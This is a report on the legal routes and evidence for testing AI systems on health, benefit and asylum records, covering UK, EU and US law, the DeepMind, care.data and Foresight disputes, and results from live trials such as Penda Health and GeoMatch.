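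The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but data protection law still applies to that work (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The European Commission has proposed recognising AI development as a possible legitimate interest under the GDPR, subject to a balancing test and a right to object (Digital Watch, *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*). A related proposal would make an exception for sensitive information that ends up in training data (ztfr.eu, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*). Testers can't rely on either proposal unless it becomes law.

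### European health records from 2029

EU testers will get a more direct route to health records through the European Health Data Space. Its rules on reuse will apply from March 2029 to most kinds of data, including electronic health records, and from March 2031 to the rest, including genomic data, according to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*. A tester will apply to a national health data access body for a permit, then work in a secure environment from which nobody can download personal data. The access body may supply pseudonymised records only if anonymised ones aren't enough. Countries outside the EU can apply to join the scheme's network from March 2035.

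A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms among the uses the regulation permits. This permission is limited because the regulation treats such testing as a form of scientific research. Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations*, interpret research as including innovation and AI, but only if the work is scientifically rigorous and relevant to public health. They expect applicants to supply a protocol, a data management plan and, where required, ethics approval.

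Their guideline isn't binding, and access bodies may interpret the regulation differently. A planned comparison of several products should qualify under either interpretation. A company that wanted records only to find bugs in one product would have a weaker case under the guideline. A hospital might rely on a different permitted purpose, improving the delivery of care. The regulation expressly prohibits some uses, such as marketing and decisions that harm individuals, but any other use outside the six permitted purposes is also forbidden.

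### Does a duty of confidence apply?

In Britain, anyone using patient records must comply with both the UK GDPR and a duty of confidentiality, which courts have long enforced separately from data protection law. Patients expect doctors to keep their information private, but a doctor can assume that they agree to share it with others who treat them. That assumption generally doesn't cover testing software, because testing isn't part of a patient's own care. This distinction mattered in the dispute over records that the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave to Google's DeepMind.

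Removing identifying details before outsiders see a record usually avoids a breach of confidence. In the 1999 Source Informatics case, the Court of Appeal held that pharmacists would not breach patients' confidence by passing on anonymised prescription data. A team is more likely to need permission if outsiders must see names, for example to link two sets of records or to remove names from doctors' notes.

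In England and Wales, regulations under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 can set aside the duty of confidence for medical purposes, which include research and managing health services. Applicants must show that they can't practically ask for consent or use anonymised data. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent panel, reviews each application. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which regulates health research in England, makes the decision on research projects, and the health secretary decides on others. Research also needs approval from an ethics committee. Section 251 deals only with confidence, so the project must still comply with the UK GDPR. Scotland has its own panel for access to patient data.

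Benefit records have a different protection, which makes it an offence for DWP staff to disclose a claimant's information without lawful authority. The Digital Economy Act 2017 can supply that authority by letting public bodies disclose information for research without breaching confidence. The UK Statistics Authority must accredit the project, the researchers and whoever prepares the data, and the research must be in the public interest. Someone also has to remove identifying details before the researchers get access.

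This power doesn't cover bodies that only provide health services or adult social care, or information that other authorities hold in connection with those services. A university therefore couldn't use it to get hospital files. The university could probably use it to get medical evidence in a PIP file like Carol's, because DWP holds that evidence to decide a benefit claim. But her file contains her own account of her life and a letter from her GP, and removing everything that might identify her would be much harder than deleting a few columns from a table. The Act also doesn't require DWP to share anything. If DWP ran the test itself, it wouldn't need the research power because no file would leave the department.

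### May people opt out?

Anyone in England can register a national data opt-out to stop the use of their confidential patient information for research and planning. The opt-out generally applies when a project relies on section 251. It doesn't apply if the patient has agreed to the specific project or if the information no longer identifies them. Patients can also tell their GP surgery not to share their identifiable record for anything except their care.

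A project that uses only de-identified records may therefore include people who have opted out nationally. This makes the test more representative. But many of them probably thought they had opted out of all such projects. A team should tell the public plainly whose records it uses, even if the law doesn't require a new notice to every patient.

The UK GDPR also gives people a right to object to some uses of their data, though researchers can claim an exemption if honouring objections would seriously impair the research. Under the EHDS, people will be able to opt out and later reverse that decision. The European Commission says some important public-interest uses may continue despite an opt-out, under strict safeguards. American patients can ask a hospital to restrict how it uses their records, but the hospital can usually refuse.

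### Research, service evaluation or product development?

The same test on the same files can need different approvals depending on its aim. The HRA counts a study as research if it is meant to produce new knowledge that applies beyond the service under study. A service evaluation assesses how well a current service works, mainly to inform the people who run it. Product development isn't a separate category, so a company has to check whether its project meets the definition of research.

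| Project | Likely category | Consequences in England |
|---|---|---|
| GP practices check how well a medication tool they already use works for their patients | Service evaluation | Local approval. Any section 251 application goes to the health secretary. |
| A university compares several tools to learn how reliable they are in general | Research | HRA approval. An ethics committee reviews the project if the researchers need identifiable records without consent. |
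| A company tests an unfinished tool on NHS records so that it can sell a better one | Usually research | As for the university, and the company also needs its own legal ground and a contract with the NHS. |

The routes differ because checking a service is part of running it, while research uses people's information mainly to benefit others. Ethics committees exist partly to judge whether that use is fair to the people concerned. Companies also have a commercial interest, so when one is involved the NHS also has to settle what the company may keep and who benefits from the product.

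A test before purchase is hard to classify as either research or service evaluation. An NHS manager might call it a service evaluation because she only wants to choose a product and no patient's care will change. But it could also count as research, because nobody uses the system yet, so there is no current service to evaluate, and a comparison of eight products would interest other hospitals. Publishing the results doesn't make it research, because people publish service evaluations too. The HRA has an online tool to help teams decide, and a team should keep a copy of the result.

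Data protection law has its own definition of research. The 2025 Act covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or not, and expressly includes technological development. The House of Lords voted to require all such research to be in the public interest, because some members feared that AI companies would claim to be doing research so that they could reuse personal data for product development. The government had the requirement removed in the Commons because it considered the word "scientific" and the Act's safeguards sufficient protection.

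This dispute matters less for most tests on public records. The condition for using health or ethnicity data in research still requires a public interest, and a company can't avoid that requirement by calling its work scientific. The definition of scientific research matters more for records that contain nothing sensitive. The EU GDPR's preamble also includes technological development and privately funded research, but the European Data Protection Supervisor argued in 2020 that research should aim mainly to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, not to serve private interests.

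If the project counts as research under the UK GDPR, the team can reuse data that a service collected for another purpose, keep them longer and claim exemptions from some individual rights. In return, it must avoid causing substantial damage or distress, and it can't use the data to make decisions about particular people unless the project is approved medical research.

That limit can cause a problem in medication tests if a reviewer notices that a patient is taking two drugs that could kill her. The team should agree before the test how the NHS will identify such a patient and warn her GP. The warning is part of her care, and the NHS should handle it separately from the research.

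### American rules depend on who holds the record

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR for these records. The health privacy law HIPAA covers most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and companies that handle patient data for them. It distinguishes research from quality improvement, much as the HRA does. A hospital can use records to assess and improve its own quality without asking patients, as long as producing general knowledge isn't the main purpose. For research, it normally needs each patient's written permission or a waiver from a review board.

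HIPAA doesn't protect de-identified data. One standard way to de-identify a record is to remove 18 kinds of detail, including almost all dates except the year, but without exact dates a tester can't freeze the file as it stood on a given day. An expert can instead certify that the risk of identification is very small. A hospital can also share a "limited data set", which keeps dates but omits names and other direct identifiers. Sharing it for research doesn't require a waiver if the recipient signs an agreement on how to use it.

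The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that federal agencies hold about citizens and permanent residents. An agency's staff can use a record if they need it for their duties, so an agency can often test a system internally. To share a record with outsiders, the agency needs an exception or the written consent of the person the record describes. The exception for statistical research requires the agency to share records in a form that doesn't identify individuals. An agency could also rely on a "routine use" that it has announced publicly and that is compatible with its reason for collecting the record.

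State agencies hold most unemployment claims, so these have their own confidentiality rules. Under *What are the exceptions to the confidentiality requirement?* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, a state may disclose claims to public officials for their official duties, which include research on the law they administer. It may also disclose them to an official's contractor. State law must authorise the disclosure, and the disclosure must not interfere with running the programme. Under the same code's *What safeguards and security requirements apply to disclosed information?*, recipients must protect the files and can face penalties under state law for unauthorised disclosure.

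The same regulations let states disclose appeal records and decisions after removing social security numbers, if other laws allow it. A tester might get these records more easily than those of ordinary claims, but they would cover only disputed cases.

### How three tests got approval

The NHS medication study, the eye screening comparison and the Colorado trial all used past cases, and none of them asked each person for permission to take part in that particular test. They took different routes:

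| | Medication study | Eye screening comparison | Colorado trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval described | Regional NHS data access group | HRA and the hospital trust's information governance team | Partnership with the state and federal labour departments |
| Ethics committee | None mentioned | Not needed, according to the HRA's toolkit | None mentioned |
| Records used | Pseudonymised histories without notes | Pseudonymised images, with grades and patient details held separately | Claim records, including claimants' and employers' accounts |
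| Choice described | NHS organisations could withdraw their patients | Patients agree to data collection and use when they join the programme | None |

For the medication study, Normand and colleagues submitted an access request and a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data. The regional group then gave the researchers access for five months. The organisations responsible for the records, which would include GP practices, could withdraw their patients, but that alone did not give each patient a choice.

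The paper mentions no section 251 approval. The group may have decided that pseudonymised histories were no longer confidential once the team held them, or the regional programme may already have had approvals that covered the project. It also isn't clear whether the group classed the study as research. It produced general findings about how LLMs fail, which suggests it was research under the HRA's definition, but the local NHS could also have seen it as an evaluation of a possible tool for its own medication reviews.

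The eye study has the clearest record. Rudnicka and colleagues give the reference number of the HRA approval and explain that the project didn't need an ethics committee because the data were pseudonymised and the results would appear only as totals. The hospital trust approved the impact assessment in December 2022. Clinical staff removed the identifying details before uploading the images, which greatly reduced the confidentiality problem because outsiders didn't need to see patients' names.

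The agreement patients gave when they joined the programme also helps, but it probably couldn't serve as consent under the UK GDPR by itself. That consent has to be specific, and few patients would have expected eight companies' software to analyse their photographs. A public task and the research condition would be a firmer basis.

Magesh and colleagues describe how Colorado protected claimants' privacy, but they don't give the legal basis for the trial. Only authorised people could enter the state's secure environment. The exceptions for research by officials and for their contractors would fit this arrangement, if Colorado law allowed it. The trial also studied the eight adjudicators, and US rules normally require that a board review federally supported research on people. The rules exempt some studies of public benefit programmes, which might explain why the paper doesn't mention a review.

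Colorado's arrangement may be the most useful model for DWP. Outside researchers could work under contract on DWP's own systems and for DWP's purposes, without first removing every identifying detail from thousands of letters. They would otherwise need DWP's permission to publish, so the contract should guarantee their right to publish unfavourable results.

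## Why were some NHS data projects stopped?

The medication and eye screening studies seem to have gone ahead without public objections. Other NHS data projects had to stop or change after patients and GPs learned how patient records were being used, even though the people running the projects believed they had permission.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, Google's AI company. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that warns doctors when blood tests suggest a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams used a fixed NHS formula and was not trained on the records. The trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test the app's safety before doctors relied on it.

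The trust treated the test as part of patients' care, so it didn't ask for their consent or apply to set aside the duty of confidence. Few people knew how much data DeepMind had until *New Scientist* published the agreement in April 2016. Fiona Caldicott was then the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of patient data. She concluded that the trust had shared the records to test an app, not to treat anyone, so it couldn't assume that patients agreed.

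In July 2017 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law. Patients would not have expected this use of their records, and the trust had not told them enough for them to object. The ICO was also not persuaded that a safety test needed 1.6 million records. The trust had argued that anyone might arrive with a kidney injury, and that the app needed their old blood results for comparison. That is a good reason for a live service to hold everyone's records, but a test before launch could have used a sample.

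The ICO let the partnership continue and did not fine the trust, but it required the trust to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future tests, assess the privacy risks and pay for an independent audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams, which was by then in service, was lawful.

A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people for misusing private information. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Because he was suing for everyone, Prismall could rely only on facts that were true of every patient, and some of the records contained very little information. The courts did not decide whether a patient with a more sensitive record could have won an individual claim.

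### Two national collections of GP records

NHS England's care.data programme was meant to combine GP and hospital records for research and planning. In January 2014 NHS England sent households a leaflet about the programme. The leaflet contained no opt-out form, and many people didn't remember receiving it. NHS England postponed collecting the records that February. Days later, news broke that an NHS body had given hospital data to insurance actuaries. The government closed the programme in 2016.

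In May 2021 NHS Digital announced that it would start collecting records from every GP practice in England on 1 July, which left patients about six weeks to opt out. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked for a delay, and more than a million people registered a national opt-out in June. The government postponed the start to September, then indefinitely. It promised that researchers would have to use the data inside a trusted research environment and that people who opted out later could have their data deleted.

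### How Foresight got its data

NHS Digital, which later merged into NHS England, already had a copy of most people's coded GP records. It had begun collecting them in 2020 for work on Covid-19. A legal direction from the government required practices to take part (NHS England, *Transparency notice GPES data for pandemic planning and research COVID 19*). GPs still had a strong interest in what happened next, because each practice is legally responsible for the records it holds (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*).

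NHS Digital agreed to share these records and other data with a consortium of universities studying Covid-19 and heart disease. Its independent advisers reviewed the agreement repeatedly between 2020 and 2022, and a separate advisory group with members from the BMA and RCGP considered it in 2020 and 2021. The agreement let the universities approve new projects themselves, subject to an oversight committee that included someone from the NHS. NHS Digital's independent advisers and their successors did not review the individual projects, as the health minister Gillian Merron explained in a written answer to Parliament, *Medical Records* (2025).

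One of those projects was Foresight, in which researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model to treat a medical history like a sentence and predict the next event, such as a heart attack after years of high blood pressure. They started from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, according to *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025). Meta had no access to the records.

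The researchers trained the model inside NHS England's secure data environment. The dataset covered 57 million people and more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The researchers could test the model retrospectively by comparing its predictions with what had happened to patients.

### From launch to pause in three weeks

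The universities and the NHS announced Foresight on 7 May 2025, with supportive quotes from ministers. On 13 May, a member of the National Data Guardian's panel brought up the project. The National Data Guardian (2025), Nicola Byrne, confirmed that nobody had yet involved her office in discussions about it.

Two days later, NHS England told its Advisory Group for Data that using data for such a project was "novel" and that it was examining the governance, according to *AGD minutes 15th May 2025*. By then the researchers had already trained the model.

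The joint IT committee of the BMA and RCGP wrote to NHS England that month to question whether Foresight was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee wanted NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May and asked its own data protection officer to review it. It had also told the consortium to start no more projects under the agreement, according to NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025*.

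### What the two sides disagree about

The GP bodies objected to how the project was handled, but did not argue against all training of AI on patient records. David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs hadn't known data collected for Covid-19 research was being used this way, and that it was unclear whether the correct processes had been followed. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, feared that losing patients' trust would undermine the benefits of AI, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

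According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England replied that the GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement, that only approved researchers could use the data, and that staff checked any results before releasing them. These safeguards protect patients' privacy but don't address the GPs' main objection. The group last advised on the agreement in July 2021, about two years before Foresight began, so it can't have considered this model.

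The researchers argued that a model needs records from the whole population to work for everyone, including minorities and people with rare diseases. Members of the public had helped approve the project, which was restricted to Covid-19 research, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supplied the computing, could not see the data or the model.

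It is harder to say whether Foresight was Covid-19 research. Its formal title described a model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", but the announcement was about predicting hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses in general. The pandemic affected all of these, so a broad definition of Covid-19 research could cover almost any health research from those years.

NHS England's advisers took a narrower view in June 2025, when they examined the consortium's last eight proposed projects. They supported four and rejected the other four, mostly because Covid-19 wasn't central enough to them, according to NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). One rejected project was about emergency visits for dental problems. The group did not assess Foresight, but it might well have rejected a general prediction model for the same reason.

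The campaign group medConfidential complained to the ICO and the National Data Guardian in July. It pointed out in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) that NHS England's public register listed the consortium's agreement but not Foresight. The consortium listed its projects on its own website, where few patients would have looked.

medConfidential also argued that the records were still personal data. A woman who has given birth three times probably has a unique combination of dates in her record, and anyone who knew those dates could find the rest of her medical history. The researchers had not assessed whether the model itself contained personal data, according to the complaint.

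The dispute also involved opt-outs. The Covid-19 collection excluded people who had told their GP surgery not to share their records, but NHS England didn't apply the national opt-out. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for pandemic work. If Foresight was not pandemic work, that justification doesn't apply, although NHS England could still argue that the opt-out doesn't cover de-identified records.

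The evidence does not support all of the complaint. It accuses Health Data Research UK, the charity behind the consortium's data centre, of deceiving the public, but Merron's answer shows that the agreement allowed the consortium to approve projects. It also says the advisers rejected most of the last eight projects, when they rejected four. The complaint is strongest on a narrower point, that NHS England told the public it would review each use of GP data and then let others do so.

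### Where Foresight stands in late 2026

Foresight still appears to be paused. NHS England has not published the result of its data protection officer's review, and the ICO has not issued a public ruling. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about the model, the ICO withheld part of the information, according to its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers found a breach of the law, a failure to follow NHS policy or only poor communication.

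The researchers have since released a preprint, but it contains no results from the secure environment. According to medConfidential, the team had not asked staff to check any results for release before the pause, and has not submitted the project for approval since. The group also asks what justified the optimistic launch publicity, though most of it described what the model "could" do, and the researchers had published earlier work at two NHS trusts. Without results, nobody can say how well the national model predicts illness or whether it works equally well for minorities, which was the main reason for training it on everyone's records.

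### Why GPs supported OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers run code on GP records without seeing them, also began as a Covid-19 project, and the BMA and RCGP backed it. Its published log shows who ran which analysis, so a GP could check whether a project matched the stated purpose.

OpenSAFELY's organisers also waited for permission to go beyond Covid-19. In June 2025, its oversight board discussed a fall in publications, caused by shrinking interest in Covid-19 research, and urged NHS England to finish the work on wider permissions (OpenSAFELY, 2025). More than a year earlier, NHS England had attended a meeting of the National Data Guardian's panel about OpenSAFELY (National Data Guardian, 2024), and it wrote to practices about the expansion before the change took effect. OpenSAFELY lost some research by waiting, but it avoided a dispute like the one over Foresight.

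### What the public thinks

In 2021 three citizens' juries, with support from the National Data Guardian, spent several days hearing evidence about ways the NHS had shared data during the pandemic. Jurors supported OpenSAFELY most strongly and considered it the most transparent and secure. They weren't asked about training AI, so their support doesn't show what they would have thought of Foresight.

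In a 2024 survey by the Health Foundation, a charity, about three-quarters of people in the UK supported the use of at least some of their health data to develop AI for the NHS. Children and young people also broadly support health data research but want safeguards, according to NIHR Oxford Health BRC's *Children and young people broadly support health data research*. But it is easy to agree to share "some" data, and someone who would share an eye scan might still refuse to share notes about depression.

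People are more divided over commercial access. In a 2016 Ipsos MORI survey for Wellcome, 61% would rather let companies use health data for research than lose the benefits, but 17% opposed it under any circumstances. Distrust of one company may also lead people to opt out altogether. In September 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that mistrust of Palantir, the American company that supplies an NHS data platform, was driving opt-outs. Opt-outs had risen by roughly 60,000 in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*).

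That is about 0.1% of England's population, far fewer than the million or more who opted out in June 2021. It still matters to researchers with no connection to Palantir, because the national opt-out doesn't let patients refuse one company access to their data while allowing a university to use it.

### What separates the cases

| Project | Known purpose of the data | Position of GP bodies | Companies' access | Outcome |
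|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free and DeepMind | Patients' own care | Not involved | DeepMind held identifiable records | Continued after changes |
| care.data | Research and planning, poorly explained | Raised concerns | Could have applied for data | Closed |
| 2021 GP collection | Research and planning, at short notice | Asked for a delay | Could have applied for data | Postponed indefinitely |
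| Foresight | Covid-19 research | Asked for a pause | Supplied computing only | Paused |
| OpenSAFELY | Covid-19 research, then wider use with new permission | Supported it | GP software suppliers already held the records | Expanding |

The clearest difference between OpenSAFELY and Foresight is that OpenSAFELY's team got agreement to a new use of the data before starting it, and published what it did. Foresight was halted even though companies were kept away from the data and the model never left the secure environment. OpenSAFELY won support even though it works with commercial software suppliers.

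Five cases can't show which feature mattered most. OpenSAFELY also keeps researchers from seeing individual records, and GPs might have supported it less without that protection. Opt-outs alone are a poor explanation, because patients can opt out only if they know about the project.

### What a tester should do differently

The Royal Free case applies directly to AI evaluation because it was about a test. A tester should be able to explain why she needs each record. A random sample of 10,000 patients would have been enough to estimate the overall error rate closely. The eye screening team used far more records, but it had calculated in advance how many it needed to compare ethnic groups. The ICO found no comparable justification for the Royal Free's 1.6 million records.

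Foresight is a less exact guide to evaluations, because testing a model doesn't leave traces of patients in it, as training can. A test also needs data on far fewer patients, and the team can delete its working files afterwards. But the GPs' objection about purpose would still apply. A team that used the Covid-19 collection to test whether an LLM can review medication would be using the data for something GPs had not agreed to, however few records it read.

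A tester who relies on an existing agreement should therefore ask for a review of the test itself and state in the application that it involves AI. NHS England's advisers had to ask whether any of the consortium's last eight projects involved AI. They also wanted whoever is responsible for the data to know how people will use a model after the project ends. For a test, that means saying beforehand whether a vendor will receive the results and may use them to improve its product.

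Before anyone opens a record, the public register should list the test, its approvals, the number of patients and the companies involved. If the test uses GP data, GP bodies should see the plan at the same stage. This could add weeks or months to a project, but Foresight's researchers have been waiting since May 2025.

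## Does a good test result mean a safe service?

A retrospective test shows only how a system would have handled closed cases. The safety of a live service also depends on what staff do with the system's output, how claimants respond, and whether anyone notices mistakes.

### What past cases can't show

Staff may follow bad advice, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did when a chatbot gave them wrong suggestions, or they may stop using the system. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that made benefits caseworkers more accurate in a randomised trial, but its use tended to decline during a 14-week live pilot. Staff can also work around a system. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which child welfare workers overrode a tool's recommendations or changed what they entered to get a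 different result. The altered entries then become part of the administrative data that may be used in the next test.

Claimants adapt too. If advisers learn that a system looks for certain phrases from the PIP rules, those phrases will appear on many more forms. A test on older forms won't show how well the system works on these new ones, or what happens when the rules change.

A good test result may not hold under a heavy caseload. A tester can run files one at a time and give reviewers as long as they need, but in a recession thousands of claims may arrive at once, and staff have less time to check each output.

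Finally, because of selective labels, the records don't show which claimants were wrongly refused but never appealed.

### How many cases does it take to rule out a rare harm?

If a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence. For small *p*, it is about 3 ÷ *n*:

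| Cases with no serious error | Error rate could still be | Errors in a million claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 277 | 1.1% | About 11,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

In the NHS medication study of 277 patients, the clinician found one failure that could have caused severe harm. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, or 1.7% for a sample with 277 high-risk patients.

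The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they miss half, the limit doubles. At 20 minutes a file, one expert would need about six years to review 30,000 files.

A tester can do better by looking for known dangers, though this won't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Suppose one patient in 1,000 takes a drug that is dangerous with failing kidneys. If the system makes no serious error on 300 of these patients, its error rate in that group is probably below 1%, which would be fewer than 10 such errors per million patients overall.

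The Government Digital Service reports that the safeguards on GOV.UK Chat, a live service, stopped all 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response. By the same arithmetic, up to 0.6% of similar attempts could still succeed, and people may invent better ones.

### Would a test have prevented past failures?

Three well-known failures in benefits administration combined wrong outputs with bad policy and poor ways to challenge a decision:

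| | Wrong outputs | Policy | Challenging a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment fraud, 2013–2015 | Fraud findings against innocent people | Software could decide fraud cases without staff | Poor explanations of the accusation |
| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Debts that people didn't owe | No legal basis for debts calculated from average income alone | People had to disprove debts, often with old payslips |
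| Dutch childcare benefits, until 2019 | Risk scores that counted foreign nationality against parents | Repayment of the whole benefit for small mistakes | Courts upheld the strict repayment rule |

A small test would have caught Michigan's errors. MIDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and a state review of some of them found that it was wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). At that error rate, if an expert had checked ten randomly chosen findings, the chance that five or more were correct would have been about 1 in 3,000.

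The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) says the agency also had to review about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. A state audit found that the agency needed to explain fraud accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A test of the software's decisions would have missed this problem, because a file may contain the letter accusing a claimant of fraud without showing whether the claimant understood it.

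Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits with no income. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would flag her for undeclared earnings while on benefits. Officials could have found this error by comparing the averages with payslips from a few hundred past cases.

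But if the reference answer had been the department's own formula, Robodebt would have scored 100%. Whether the department could lawfully base a debt on that formula was a question for lawyers, and government lawyers had raised doubts in 2014. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled against the method. The department didn't appeal against those rulings but kept using the method in other cases.

In the Netherlands, comparing the risk scores of Dutch and foreign parents would have exposed the model's use of nationality, but not the harshest part of the scandal, the demand that parents repay everything. The country's highest administrative court accepted that demand until October 2019, so a test that used its rulings as reference answers would have counted the demand as correct. A public body therefore needs a legal review of the policy and a usable route of appeal, however well its system scores.

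### Fewer errors in Nairobi, but no clear gain for patients

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested an LLM called AI Consult on live visits in early 2025. As a clinician fills in the record, the system checks the notes, diagnosis and treatment, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but can reject its advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to the system. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Independent doctors then rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each record came from.

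After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Of their patients, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better eight days later, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, but that difference could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

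Several problems became clear only in live use. At first, clinicians left serious alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as in the group that couldn't see them. The system had also slowed because so many people were using it at once. Penda made it faster, coached staff and told them how they compared with colleagues, and the share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%. Visits with the system still took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, that might add more than an hour and a half to the day.

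Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, and Penda found no case in which the system's advice had actively caused harm. If staff had noticed and reported every case of such harm in the AI group's 20,589 visits, the rate would be at most about one visit in 7,000, but it is unlikely that they did.

A second trial in the same network measured patients' health more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed more than 9,000 patients of 103 clinicians for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the system, but its range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The notes and treatment plans were better with the system. An expert panel considered 4.2% of a sample of 1,000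 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to measure modest changes in deaths or hospital stays.

### Better notes don't always mean better care

Reviewers who read only the record may reward a system for improving what staff write. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from an LLM. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

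Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and liked the feedback. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed no significant increase in the number of illnesses detected.

The health workers did not filter out bad advice either. They followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. The doctors at the clinics may have made mistakes too, but they had information missing from the file. The gains Korom and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect fuller notes.

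### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office tried an LLM that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases in 2024. The first had 60 decision-makers with the tool and 15 without, and the second had 45 with it and 15 without. The decision-makers worked in two units chosen because they were available.

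Staff with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results in both groups. But specialists had first read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot couldn't show how those errors would affect decisions.

At the same rate, 10,000 cases would produce 900 faulty summaries. If checking each summary took 23 minutes, the saving would disappear. The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, which made them harder to check.

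There is little evidence on harm. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool, too few to compare outcomes for every group of applicants. They recorded their own times, and the department relied on interviews to find out whether summaries had influenced their decisions, though people may not know when a summary has influenced them. The Department for Business and Trade planned a better check on time savings for another AI tool, by watching staff do the same task with and without it (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*).

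Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the regulator, the ICO, agreed that the Home Office could withhold further information that someone had requested about its evaluation. The immigration law website EIN reported that a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, concluded that parts of the department's use of AI in asylum cases are likely to be unlawful, particularly if applicants aren't told about it. Applicants who don't know that a summary exists also can't point out errors in it.

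### Half the predicted benefit in Switzerland

A Swiss trial allows an unusually direct comparison between a test on records and live use. Switzerland assigns each refugee to one of 26 cantons. The GeoMatch system uses records of earlier arrivals to predict where each person is most likely to find work, then recommends a canton within fixed quotas.

A test on past records had predicted that better matching would raise employment from 15% to 26%. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of 2,000 cases, each a person or a family, that the migration authority placed between 2020 and 2023. Half received GeoMatch's recommendation and half a random canton, within identical quotas. The researchers linked each case to employment records for three years.

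After three years, GeoMatch had raised individual employment by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of 44.8%. The authors call this roughly half the predicted gain. The comparison is rough because the earlier test used more information about each refugee and wasn't required to balance nationalities between cantons.

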